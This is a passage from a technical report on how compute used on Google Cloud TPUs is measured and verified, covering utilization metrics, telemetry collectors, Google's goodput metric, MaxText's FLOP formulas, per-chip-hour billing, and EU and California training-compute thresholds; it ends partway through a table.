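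Customers can get these measurements in several ways. Cloud Monitoring, Google Cloud's general monitoring service, stores them over time and charts them. The TPU Monitoring Library gives a Python program the current values, and the tpu-info command prints similar values in a terminal. The AI Telemetry Collector runs alongside the customer's job and sends readings to Cloud Monitoring or to the customer's own monitoring system.

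### What each metric means

Google Cloud's *Monitor TPU VMs* defines the metrics that matter most for measuring use. (A VM, or virtual machine, is the rented computer through which a customer reaches the chips.)

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Duty cycle | Share of the sample period in which the chip was actively processing |
| TensorCore utilization | TensorCore operations performed, divided by the number supported in the same period |
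| Memory bandwidth utilization | Memory bandwidth used, divided by the maximum |
| Active chips | Number of chips that are not idle |
| Utilized chips | Sum of the utilization of all active chips, each as a fraction from 0 to 1 |
| Scheduled chips | Number of chips allocated to a healthy VM that is not disabled for maintenance |
| Purchased chips | Number of chips the customer has bought |

Duty cycle is based on the clock cycles that the chip spends executing HLO programs, including cycles when a program is waiting for data. For example, the sample output in Google Cloud's *Monitor with tpu-info CLI* shows four v6e chips with a duty cycle of 100% but TensorCore utilization of only about 15%. Treating the duty cycle as a share of the peak rate would give 7.9 × 10^19 FLOPs per chip per day, while 15% of the peak would give 1.2 × 10^19.

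The sample period depends on the tool. In the TPU Monitoring Library, it is five seconds unless the customer changes it. For Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a service that manages jobs on clusters of machines, Google Cloud's documentation is inconsistent. *Kubernetes metrics* gives a period of 10 seconds and one stored value every 60 seconds, which would leave five sixths of the time unmeasured. *Deploy TPU workloads in GKE Standard* gives a period of 60 seconds for the same metric, which would leave no gaps.

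GKE also uses duty cycle to estimate how much of a job's time was productive. It counts the time when every active chip has a duty cycle above 10. This is a sensible way to find stalled jobs, but a chip can exceed that threshold while doing very little arithmetic.

Memory bandwidth utilization is a poor measure of how much arithmetic a TPU does, because operations such as matrix addition can use all the available bandwidth while doing very little arithmetic.

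"Utilized chips" combines many chips into one number, which seems to make it the most convenient of these metrics for a whole cluster, but Google Cloud doesn't specify which kind of utilization it adds up. For the four chips in the tpu-info example, the total would be 4 for duty cycle and 0.6 for TensorCore utilization.

All seven metrics are gauges, so each value is a current reading rather than a running total. Google Cloud keeps running totals of other things, such as the packets a chip has sent to its neighbours and the uncorrectable errors in its memory, but not of operations.

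A customer can estimate one by multiplying average utilization by the peak rate and the time. If 1,024 v6e chips have an average TensorCore utilization of 40% for 30 days, the estimate is

1,024 × 0.40 × 918 × 10^12 × 2,592,000 = 9.7 × 10^23 FLOPs.

This is correct only if 40% utilization really means 40% of the peak bfloat16 rate, and if the readings represent the time between them.

### Two definitions of TensorCore utilization

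Google Cloud defines TensorCore utilization in two inconsistent ways. In Cloud Monitoring, it is the number of TensorCore operations performed divided by the number supported. In the TPU Monitoring Library, it is the "percentage of operations that are part of the TensorCore operations".

Suppose a chip performs 1 million operations in a period in which its TensorCore could have performed 4 million. If 900,000 of them run on the TensorCore and the rest on the SparseCores, utilization is 22.5% by Cloud Monitoring's definition and 90% by the library's. If the chip does the same work in half the time, Cloud Monitoring's figure doubles to 45%, while the library's stays at 90%. Only Cloud Monitoring's figure could be multiplied by a peak rate to estimate a total number of operations.

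The library's wording is probably imprecise. Both the library and the tpu-info command read their metrics from libtpu, and tpu-info's example shows about 15% for a busy v6e. Taken literally, the library's definition would mean that about 85% of the operations ran outside the TensorCore, which is implausible for an ordinary machine-learning program.

Cloud Monitoring's definition leaves open what an "operation" is. On GKE, according to Google Cloud, the TensorCore value is the sum of the matrix units and the vector unit. The result depends heavily on how Google weights the two. Consider a program that keeps the matrix unit fully busy and does no vector arithmetic:

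- If operations are instructions, the limits in OpenXLA's Utilization Viewer allow one matrix and 16 vector arithmetic instructions every eight cycles. The program fills one of 17 places, so its utilization is 6%.
- If operations are FLOPs, the matrix units provide about 98% of a v4 core's capacity, so utilization is 98%.

Google could also average the busy time of the two units, which would give 50%. OpenXLA's diagram of a TensorCore also includes a transpose unit and a reduction and permutation unit, which GKE's definition doesn't mention.

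In *Stop Training Blind*, a post on Google's developer forum, Chatterjee and Nasiri recommend a warning when TensorCore utilization falls below 70% during training. If the metric were a share of peak FLOP/s, most well-tuned programs would trigger this warning. Even the 54.27% that briefly looked like one of the best results in Nvidia's fleet would trigger it. This is a small hint that the metric may measure something closer to busy time, but 70% may just be a round number in an example.

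Cloud Monitoring has a separate metric for throttling, the share of clock cycles that a core skips. The documentation doesn't specify whether Google calculates the "supported" operations from the normal clock speed or from the cycles that remain after throttling. If a chip skips 10% of its cycles and is busy in all the others, its utilization is 90% by the first method and 100% by the second.

Customers can test the metric by running one large matrix multiplication in a loop for an hour, calculating its FLOP/s from 2mkn and the elapsed time, and comparing the result with the reported utilization. Repeating the test with matrices that half fill the grid would show whether the metric counts operations on padding.

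### Where the TensorCore reading comes from

TensorCore utilization very likely comes from counters on the chip, although Google doesn't name them. According to Chatterjee and Nasiri, the AI Telemetry Collector reads it through the PCIe connection between the chip and its host, whether or not a program is running. XLA's cost analysis could not supply the figure, because it needs a program to analyse. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor Cloud TPU VMs*, the metric is available only on v4 and newer chips, which suggests it needs particular hardware.

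If this is right, the metric should include the work of Pallas kernels, and probably padding and recomputed operations too. XProf can report zero operations for these kernels, so the metric would be a useful check on it, though a much less detailed one.

Google publishes neither the counters nor the formula that turns them into a percentage. An older metric, "MXU utilization", covers only the matrix unit and would be easier to interpret. It was still in beta in a list from February 2026, and Google Cloud's newer list for TPU VMs doesn't include it.

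### Ten microseconds in every second

The TPU Monitoring Library measures TensorCore utilization for 10 microseconds of every second, or 0.864 seconds a day, and customers can't change this. XProf can read counters every microsecond, but only during a profile.

A small sample can still give a good average. The random error is largest if every reading is either 0% or 100%, which is realistic because many operations last far longer than 10 microseconds. The multiplication in Austin and colleagues' example took 96 milliseconds, so a reading would usually fall entirely inside or entirely outside it.

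If a chip is busy half the time and the readings are independent, the standard deviation of one reading is 50 percentage points. The standard error of the average of n readings is 50/√n:

| Period | Readings | Time observed | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 0.6 milliseconds | 6.5 | ±12.7 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 36 milliseconds | 0.83 | ±1.6 |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 0.864 seconds | 0.17 | ±0.33 |
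| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 25.9 seconds | 0.03 | ±0.06 |

An average of 50% would normally be within 1.6 percentage points of the true value after an hour, and within about a third of a point after a day, so random error is a minor problem for a long training run. The uncertainty about what counts as an "operation" could be many times larger.

Cloud Monitoring may keep fewer readings than this. GKE stores one value every 60 seconds, and Google describes each value as covering the whole 60 seconds. If each value is the average of 60 short readings, the table still applies. If it is only the latest reading, a day contains 1,440 readings that together cover 14.4 milliseconds, and the standard error for the day rises to 1.3 points.

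Averaging over many chips may not help much, because the chips in a training job usually do the same thing at the same time. If the readings are also simultaneous, those from 1,024 chips contain little more information than those from one.

### When the training step keeps time with the readings

These error estimates are for readings taken at random points in the program's work. But a training run repeats the same step thousands of times, and the library takes its readings once a second. If a whole number of steps fits into each second, the readings keep falling on the same part of the step.

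Suppose each step takes exactly one second. The chip calculates for the first half and waits for data from other chips for the second half, so its true utilization is 50%. If the first reading falls 0.2 seconds into a step, so do all the others, and the average is 100%. If the first falls at 0.7 seconds, the average is 0%. More readings don't help, because each repeats the one before. The same happens with steps of a half or a quarter of a second, since a whole number of steps fits between readings.

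An exact match is unlikely, but a near match can also distort the result. With steps of 1.001 seconds, each reading falls one millisecond earlier in the step than the last. The readings cover the whole step in about 17 minutes, so an average over a day is reliable. With steps of 1.00001 seconds, covering the whole step takes almost 28 hours. An hour of readings covers only 36 milliseconds of the step, so its average could be close to 0% or 100%.

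Real steps vary slightly in length, which slowly spreads the readings out. If the lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of one millisecond, the timing drifts by about 60 milliseconds after 3,600 steps and 294 milliseconds after 86,400. In the example above, this drift would reduce the bias considerably over a day but not over an hour. Interruptions such as saving the model also help, because they shift the steps relative to the readings.

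A random delay before each reading would remove the problem. Google may already use one, but the documentation mentions only the one-second interval. Users can check for the bias by comparing the metric with an XProf trace of several complete steps. They can also change the batch size slightly to alter the step time. If utilization then drops from 90% to 50%, the timing of the readings is a likely cause.

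Duty cycle is less affected by this because it covers several seconds instead of an instant. If each step takes one second, a five-second period contains five complete steps.

### How the readings leave the machine

The AI Telemetry Collector runs inside the customer's VM. It is a specialized version of the OpenTelemetry Collector, an open-source program for gathering measurements, and has two receivers that work differently.

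The runtime receiver collects duty cycle and memory use from a small server inside the VM. These values come from the TPU runtime, which is part of libtpu, the library that also contains the compiler. They are available only while a machine-learning program is running. The host receiver reads TensorCore utilization and memory bandwidth utilization directly from the device, even when no program is running.

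This difference affects averages. Suppose a chip works at a 100% duty cycle for 6 hours and has no program for the other 18. Cloud Monitoring receives duty cycle readings only for the 6 hours, so their average is 100%, although the chip was busy for 25% of the day. To calculate busy time, the customer has to multiply the average by the time the readings cover. TensorCore utilization should have readings for all 24 hours.

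The collector then adds labels to each reading, such as the customer's project and the VM's identity, and converts the names to Cloud Monitoring's format. Finally, it sends the readings to Monarch, Google's global monitoring database, or makes them available to the customer's own system.

Google installs the collector on its standard TPU images, where it starts when the VM boots. Customers can stop it with a single command or replace its configuration file. According to Google Cloud's *Use a custom OS image*, this file sets the collection intervals, the destinations and which metrics to collect. On a custom image the collector is optional, and a customer who doesn't install it sends no readings this way.

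Readings can also stop by accident. A customer who wants to send them to Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system, adds it to a new list of destinations, which replaces the old one. If the customer forgets to include Google Cloud in the new list, the data no longer reach Cloud Monitoring, although the customer's own charts still work. A gap in the record is therefore weak evidence that someone wanted to hide something.

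According to Google Cloud, a job on GKE exports its duty cycle and memory use only if it uses JAX 0.4.14 or later and declares network port 8431 in its settings. TensorCore utilization comes from the VM and doesn't have these requirements. Google Cloud's *View TPU metrics on the Ray Dashboard* describes another route for jobs that use Ray, a framework for distributed programs, in which Ray requests the metrics from a Google plugin on each machine.

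All these programs run on machines the customer controls, so anyone who wants to use the readings as a meter depends on the customer's cooperation.

### Allocation records outside the machine

Google also has records that don't depend on software in the VM. Its audit logs show who requested the creation, change or deletion of a TPU resource, and when. Stopping the collector doesn't prevent these entries, because the requests go to Google's servers. Capacity Planner, a tool in preview, shows TPU use for a project, folder or whole organization, and updates its data every 24 hours.

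The metrics for scheduled and purchased chips probably come from Google's systems too, since they describe reservations and the state of the VM. Cloud Monitoring also reports active and utilized chips, but counting those requires information about what the chips are doing. Google Cloud doesn't explain where it gets that information, so we can't assume these two metrics are independent of the VM without further evidence.

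Allocation records give chip time and an upper limit on operations. In the earlier example, a customer who holds 1,024 v6e chips for 30 days has 737,280 chip-hours. At the peak bfloat16 rate, the chips could perform at most 2.4 × 10^24 FLOPs, and at the 8-bit rate twice as many operations. Both limits are below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a regulator could tell from the allocation record alone that this job did not reach it. With five times as many chips, the limit would be 1.2 × 10^25 in bfloat16, and the regulator would also need to know how busy the chips were.

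### TPU-Z and program fingerprints

TPU-Z, a debugging tool in libtpu, identifies the program running on the chip, which allocation records and utilization percentages do not. It takes a snapshot of every core attached to a host, including the program counter, the queued programs and a fingerprint of the running program. On request, it also includes the current position in the HLO graph.

Google intends TPU-Z mainly for jobs that have frozen. In a large job, one core can stop while thousands of others wait for it. An engineer can compare the snapshots to find the core that is at a different instruction or running a different program.

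Fingerprints might also help with counting by connecting a chip to a static FLOP count. An auditor could compile a developer's submitted program and check whether its fingerprint appears in snapshots from the training run. This would work only if compiling the same program always gives the same fingerprint. Google doesn't publish how it calculates fingerprints, and a different compiler version could well produce a different one.

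The other missing number is how often the program ran. Each snapshot has a run ID, which identifies one execution of a program on a core. If these IDs go up by one each time, two snapshots are enough to count the executions between them. For example, if a program has a static count of 4 × 10^15 FLOPs per chip and its run ID rises by 8,640 in a day, the chip performed about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOPs, an average of 400 TFLOP/s. Google describes run IDs only as identifiers and doesn't promise that they are consecutive, so users would have to test this first.

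The TPU Monitoring Library allows a rougher estimate of the number of executions. Its metric for HLO execution times gives the mean and several percentiles, but no count. If the mean is 10 milliseconds and the duty cycle is 100%, the core completed about 500 executions in five seconds. The estimate assumes the mean covers the same five seconds, which the documentation doesn't confirm.

If a program starts and finishes between two snapshots, its fingerprint appears in neither, though a jump in the run ID might reveal that it ran. TPU-Z runs inside the customer's VM, and fingerprints are not among the TPU metrics that Google Cloud lists for Cloud Monitoring, so anyone who wants a history of them has to save the snapshots. Even with a perfect record of fingerprints and executions, operation totals calculated from it would include the errors in the static count.

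## Operation counts in fleet management, billing and law

Google judges how productive its own TPUs are by ML Productivity Goodput, a metric based partly on the number of operations each program requires, rather than relying on duty cycle or similar percentages. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., MLSys 2026) describes how Google applies the metric to the TPUs that run its internal workloads.

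### ML Productivity Goodput

The metric is the product of three fractions:

ML Productivity Goodput = Scheduling Goodput × Runtime Goodput × Program Goodput.

| Fraction | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Goodput | Chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once | Chip time of the whole fleet |
| Runtime Goodput | Chip time spent on progress that a job has saved | Chip time in which jobs have all their chips |
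| Program Goodput | Time the program would take at the chip's peak rate | Time it actually takes |

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours in a day. Jobs have all their chips for 22,800 of these (95%) and make saved progress in 20,520 (90% of 22,800). At the peak rate, the same work would take 10,260 chip-hours (50% of 20,520). Multiplying the three percentages gives about 43%, the same as dividing 10,260 by 24,000, because the intermediate terms cancel.

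Training jobs save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which they can resume after a failure. If a job fails 50 minutes after its last checkpoint, Runtime Goodput counts those 50 minutes as unproductive, even though the chips did the arithmetic. Excluding that time makes sense for a fleet manager, but a record of executed operations would have to include the lost work.

For Program Goodput, Google calculates the ideal time from the operations and shapes in the unoptimized HLO graph. Wongpanich and colleagues chose this graph because the ordinary roofline model depends on the compiler's decisions, such as which operations to fuse or recompute. Scores from the roofline model can be high for individual operations that run close to the peak rate, and can fall when a change lowers utilization, even if the whole program finishes sooner.

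Program Goodput does not count operations that the compiler adds, so recomputation does not inflate it. Suppose a training step requires 3 × 10^15 FLOPs per chip and takes 10 seconds on a v6e. If the compiler then adds recomputation of the forward pass, the chip executes 4 × 10^15 FLOPs in 12 seconds. Utilization measured by executed operations rises from 33% to 36% of the chip's peak, although training has become slower. Program Goodput, which uses 3 × 10^15 FLOPs in both cases, falls from 33% to 27%.

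The unoptimized graph still includes any recomputation the programmer requested with `jax.checkpoint`. In that case, Program Goodput would also rise to 36% unless Google subtracts the extra operations. Pallas kernels also pose a problem. They are custom calls even before optimization, so Google must get their operation counts from somewhere else or leave them out. Wongpanich and colleagues don't discuss this problem.

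These errors matter less here than they would in a total, because Google's engineers use Program Goodput to see which compiler changes helped. They track it on a fixed set of the 150 most costly workloads. If the count for one of these programs is 20% too low, it is 20% too low both before and after the change, so the relative improvement is still correct.

### The case against occupancy and duty cycle

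Occupancy is the share of chips that the scheduler has allocated to jobs. Wongpanich and colleagues object that an allocated chip may be waiting for data or running badly optimized code. Occupancy can also stay high while frequent interruptions keep a long training job from saving much progress. In the example above, occupancy would be at least 95%, more than twice the fleet's goodput.

They object to duty cycle because it doesn't show how much of the matrix units' capacity a program uses, and because it can be high while the chip does redundant calculations. The second objection also applies to a count of executed operations, which would include the redundant ones.

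They also reject capacity, the number of chips available, as a measure of what jobs can use. A job that needs thousands of chips in one connected group can't run if the free chips are spread across several data centers.

Google reports Scheduling Goodput above 95% for jobs of every size. It is highest for very large and very small jobs, because the scheduler tends to interrupt medium-sized ones instead. An automatic tuning system now covers about 70% of the TPU training fleet. The paper doesn't give an absolute figure for the fleet's Program Goodput or a total operation count, so outsiders can't use it to estimate how much computing Google does.

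### Why MaxText ignores XLA's count

MaxText also counts the operations a model requires, but it uses a formula instead of an HLO graph. According to MaxText's *Performance metrics*, the library adds up the operations in one training step's matrix multiplications, counting two per multiply-add. It divides the sum by the step time, which it measures with Python's clock on the host. Dividing the resulting rate by the chip's peak rate gives model FLOPs utilization (MFU).

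MFU equals the ideal step time divided by the measured one, so a program with an MFU of 25% could in principle run four times as fast. This relationship is the main reason for MaxText's choice. The operation count stays the same unless the model changes, so halving the step time doubles MFU.

XLA's count lacks this property because it changes with the implementation. It includes recomputation and auxiliary operations, such as some that rearrange data in mixture-of-experts models. According to MaxText, the count may also be inaccurate for programs with Pallas kernels.

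A formula avoids these problems, but someone has to write the right one for each type of model. MaxText's own formula was wrong for a while. In most language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so about half of all pairs need no calculation. MaxText originally counted every pair:

attention FLOPs = 4 × s² × b × h × d,

where s is the length of the text, b the number of texts in the batch, h the number of heads and d the head dimension. This is the forward pass of one layer. The corrected formula has a 2 in place of the 4. For one text of 8,192 tokens and 64 heads of 128 dimensions, the count falls from 2.2 to 1.1 trillion.

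According to MaxText, attention generally accounts for about 10% of a model's FLOPs with texts of 8,000 tokens and may reach about 90% with 128,000. The two figures can't both apply to the same model. Attention FLOPs per token grow in proportion to the length of the text, so making the text 16 times longer raises attention's share from 10% to 64%. The share would have to be 36% at 8,000 tokens to reach 90% at 128,000.

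Either way, the correction is large for long texts. If attention is 64% of the corrected total, the old formula gave a total 64% too high. A reported MFU of 50% would fall to about 30%, although the program's speed would not change.

MaxText later made similar corrections for models whose tokens attend only to a limited stretch of text. With a window of 4,096 tokens and a text of 131,072, the formula for full causal attention counts about 16 times too many operations. MFU figures from two training libraries are therefore comparable only if both count attention operations the same way.

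### Customers pay for chip time

Google doesn't need any of these counts to bill its cloud customers. In September 2024, Google Cloud stated on its TPU product page that "All Cloud TPU pricing is per chip-hour". The price list in Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* uses the same unit for flex-start, a cheaper option for customers who can wait for chips to become free. Dividing these prices by the chips' peak bfloat16 rates gives the lowest possible cost of an operation:

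| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^18 FLOPs at the peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| v6e | $1.35 | $0.41 |
| v5e | $0.60 | $0.85 |
| v5p | $2.10 | $1.27 |

The actual cost per operation depends on how well the program uses the chip. Renting 256 v6e chips for a day costs $8,294. At 40% of the peak rate, they perform 8.1 × 10^21 FLOPs in that day, so 10^18 FLOPs cost $1.02. At 10%, the bill is the same and each operation costs four times as much.

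Under an older Google Cloud price list, *Cloud TPU pricing*, customers paid the full price whenever the machine was in the state "READY", even if it wasn't running a program. Google billed single devices by the second.

A bill that lists chip-hours is good evidence of chip time, since the provider and the customer both have a reason to check it. A dollar total alone isn't enough. Google listed the v5p from $4.20 per chip-hour in September 2024, twice the flex-start price, so a $4.2 million bill could represent 1 million chip-hours or 2 million.

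### How the EU estimates training compute

Chip time is only one input to the operation count used in law. The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs poses "systemic risk", and its developer has additional duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate a model's total FLOPs. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

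Developers may use any method, and the guidelines describe two. The hardware-based estimate is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip and U the average utilization. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

The architecture-based estimate multiplies the number of operations in one forward and backward pass by the number of passes. For some large language models, the Commission accepts a shorter formula,

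C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens used for training. Each parameter takes about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The formula applies only to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, it would give a total about ten times too high.

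It also leaves out attention between tokens, and the Commission's test for when this is acceptable is almost certainly wrong. Under the test, a model should have many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For an input of 131,072 tokens, the threshold is 10,923 parameters, and any modern language model has far more. The test makes sense if it refers to the model's width, the length of the vector that represents each token. A typical layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, so its ordinary multiplications take 24d² FLOPs per token in the forward pass. Attention over n tokens adds an average of 2nd FLOPs per token. The ratio of attention to ordinary multiplications is n/(12d), which is small only if d is much larger than n/12.

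The earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model has a width of 8,192. With texts of 131,072 tokens, attention adds 123% to the other operations, so 6PD gives less than half the total. The error stays within the Commission's permitted margin only up to about 32,000 tokens. (Developers often train on shorter texts for most of the run, which reduces the error in the total.)

The margin is 30% of the reported estimate. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOPs, the true number may be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Only an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24 keeps the whole margin below the threshold. Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

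### Which operations count

The total for the 10^25 threshold is supposed to cover all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples:

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
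| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluating the model or testing it for dangerous behavior | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation, or a reward model | No |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The list doesn't include work lost when a job fails and restarts from its last checkpoint. Those operations updated the parameters, but the finished model contains none of those updates.

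A second threshold uses a narrower count. The Commission generally considers a model "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOPs to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This count includes only computing that directly contributes to parameter updates, so it excludes the computing used to generate synthetic data.

All operations count equally, whatever their floating-point precision, so XProf's normalized rates can't be used. The hardware-based formula is also harder to apply when a program mixes formats, because the chip then has no single peak rate. If 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as bfloat16 and a program does half its operations in each, H should be 1.33 times the bfloat16 peak. The Commission explains how to average over different types of chips, but not over formats on the same chip.

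### Changes in 2026 and rules in the United States

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Developers must notify it within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOPs or learning that they will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They may therefore need to estimate the operation count before training ends, using forecasts of duration and utilization.

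The threshold may change. The Commission made reviewing it a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

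The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect in July. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists new deadlines and a ban on certain apps but no change to the rules on training compute. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models are dated July 18, 2025. Mayer Brown dates them to 2026, which could suggest a new version, but it cites the same 10^23 threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", ten times the EU's. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Under this wording, 8-bit integer arithmetic on a TPU clearly counts, whereas the EU guidelines leave this unclear. But the act doesn't provide a formula for estimating the total or specify a permitted margin of error.

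AI developers have proposed their own counting rules through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Issue Brief* agrees with the Commission that recomputation should not count and that precision should not affect the count. It is stricter about approximations, allowing them only if together they change the total by less than 5%. Its hardware method is cruder because it multiplies chip-days by the peak rate without adjusting for utilization. This gives an upper limit, which the Forum considers useful for a first assessment.

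### One training run estimated by both methods

In a hypothetical run, a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 15 trillion tokens, in texts of 8,192 tokens. The run uses 8,192 v6e chips for 30 days. Training steps take 28.5 of those days, and the rest goes to starting the job, saving checkpoints and recovering from failures.

By the short formula, the architecture-based estimate is

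6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs.

Causal attention adds about 32 billion FLOPs per token over the forward and backward passes, or 0.5 × 10^24 in total. Including it raises the estimate to 6.8 × 10^24, so the short formula is about 7% too low.

For the hardware-based estimate, the chips' capacity is

8,192 × 2,592,000 × 918 × 10^12 = 1.95 × 10^25 FLOPs.

This has to be multiplied by the utilization, which the guidelines don't define. Suppose recomputation adds 25% to the arithmetic and padding another 3%. The developer could then arrive at any of these totals:

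| Meaning of "utilization" | Value | Estimated FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Duty cycle | 95% | 1.85 × 10^25 |
| The 50% that the Commission assumes in its own examples | 50% | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Executed operations as a share of the peak | 45% | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| MFU during training steps only | 37% | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| MFU over all 30 days | 35% | 6.8 × 10^24 |

The run is well above the EU threshold when estimated from duty cycle, but below it when estimated from any other value. The Commission's 50% value gives an estimate just outside the permitted margin, because the better estimate is 30.4% lower. The estimate from executed operations is within the margin, even though it includes recomputation that shouldn't count.

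An estimate calculated from MFU over the full period matches the architecture-based estimate exactly, but the match doesn't independently confirm either one. The developer calculates MFU by dividing the model's theoretical FLOPs by the chips' capacity, so multiplying MFU by that capacity returns the same theoretical FLOPs. Both estimates therefore include any mistake in the formula, and they would agree even if the developer had left out half the layers.

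A real comparison would need a reading from the chip's counters. For a whole month, that reading would probably be Google Cloud's TensorCore utilization, although its definition is unclear, with recomputation and padding subtracted.

Synthetic data could change the result more than any of these corrections. Suppose the developer had previously used a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training data and kept a fifth of them. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and the discarded tokens count too, so this adds 4 × 10^24 FLOPs. The total rises to 1.08 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the data was generated on other chips, even a perfect record of the 8,192 training chips would not include those operations.

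## What a trustworthy TPU meter would need

An engineer can live with a number that is only roughly right. A regulator who relies on someone else's number also has to know how much of the work it covers, who produced it, who could have altered it, and whether anyone can check it. The main kinds of TPU number compare as follows:

| Number | What it leaves out | Precision | Who produces it | Who could alter it | Can an outsider recompute it? |
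|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static count | Custom kernels, possibly loop iterations, and the number of executions | Exact for ordinary matrix multiplications | Google's compiler, run by the developer | The developer, who supplies the program | Yes, from the program, the shapes and the compiler version |
| XProf rate | Everything outside the capture, and the operations in custom kernels | Good for large, regular operations | Google's profiler, run by the developer | The developer | The count, but not the time |
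| Hardware counters | Everything outside the profile | Exact for instructions, but the FLOP total could be wrong by a factor of four | The chip, read through Google's software | The developer and Google | No |
| TensorCore utilization | Periods when the collector is off | Small sampling error over a month, but an unclear definition | Google's collector in the customer's VM | The customer and Google | No |
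| Allocation records and bills | What the chips did | Exact for chip time, only an upper limit for operations | Google | Google | The customer can compare them with its own records |

### The case for static counts

Compute thresholds are a rough stand-in for a model's capability, so they should depend on the work that went into the model, not on how efficiently the chips ran. Suppose two developers train identical models on identical data. One has a well-tuned program, while the other recomputes the whole forward pass and loses 5% to padding, so its chips execute about 40% more operations. A threshold based on executed operations might apply only to the less efficient developer, even though the models are equally capable. The static count before compilation is the same for both, provided the auditor leaves out any recomputation written into the program.

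Wongpanich and colleagues chose the count before compilation for Google's own fleet for a similar reason.

An auditor can also repeat a static count without a TPU, the trained model or the training data. If the auditor and the developer get different totals, they can compare the graphs operation by operation until they find the cause. Nobody can repeat a counter reading, because it records a run that has already ended.

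An auditor who has the program can at least see what a static count misses. For a loop, the auditor can multiply the operations in the body by the number of iterations. For a hand-written kernel, the auditor can ask for the source code and count the operations instead of accepting the number its author declared.

The main objection is that a static count doesn't show whether the developer ran the program, how often, or what else the chips did.

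Repeating part of the work can fill some of this gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining compute accounting with partial re-execution of the declared work. Suppose a developer reports 420,000 training steps on 2,048 v6e chips, with 3 × 10^15 FLOPs per chip in each step. An auditor could start from a saved checkpoint, run 1,000 steps and compare the result with the developer's next checkpoint. This takes 6.1 × 10^21 FLOPs. With 256 v6e chips at 40% of the peak rate, it would take about 18 hours and cost $6,300 at Google's flex-start price. (The results might not match to the last digit, because a different number of chips can add numbers in a different order.)

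A match would be good evidence that the declared program produced this part of the training, but it would not rule out other work on the same chips. The auditor would also need the checkpoints and some of the training data, so the developer would lose much of the privacy that a static count offers.

### The case for counters

A hardware counter records what the chip did, so it counts every pass through a loop, the work of custom kernels, and only the branches the program took. OpenXLA says custom kernels are typically "black boxes" in XProf's event traces and offers run-time counters as a way to see inside them.

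A running total would also need very little storage. A 2 GHz chip that can issue one matrix instruction every eight cycles issues up to 250 million per second, and a 64-bit counter could count them for more than 2,000 years without overflowing. Hourly readings of one such counter on each of 8,192 chips would take up 47 MB in 30 days, excluding timestamps.

The best evidence for the accuracy of counters comes from Nvidia's chips. Pedersen and colleagues ran 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for five minutes each and compared the utilization from counters with the utilization calculated from the known number of operations. After they corrected for padding, the two figures were within two percentage points of each other for at least 95% of the multiplications on every combination of chip and number format.

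The counters and the training software agreed less well on real training jobs. Across 608 jobs, their figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points. The average job ran at about 25% of the peak rate, so the difference was about a quarter of that job's rate. Faulty formulas in the software caused some of it. The difference was smaller for the largest jobs, which matter most for legal thresholds, averaging below five points at every job size from 768 GPUs up.

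An auditor still has to convert a counter total into FLOPs and allow for padding and recomputation. Pedersen and colleagues describe one case in which a model training on 256 GPUs had a reported utilization of 26%, while the counters gave 34%. The software's formula had left out recomputation, and including it raised the reported figure to 33%. They count this as a correction. But the EU guidelines exclude recomputation, so 26% was the better figure under those guidelines, and a total based on the counters would have been about 30% too high.

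Access is also a difficulty, because TPU users read the counters through Google's software and rely on Google's documentation to interpret them. The software lets users turn the counters off or reset them to zero, which makes sense for debugging, but a meter needs a total that can only go up.

### The limit set by chip time

Some claims can be tested without any information about the program. A run can't perform more operations than

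number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip.

Suppose Google's records show that the developer in the example above held its 2,048 v6e chips for 45 days. At the chip's bfloat16 peak, the limit is

2,048 × 3,888,000 × 918 × 10^12 = 7.3 × 10^24 FLOPs.

Dividing a claimed total by this limit gives the utilization that the claim implies:

| Claimed FLOPs | Implied utilization | Assessment |
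|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | 123% | Impossible in bfloat16 |
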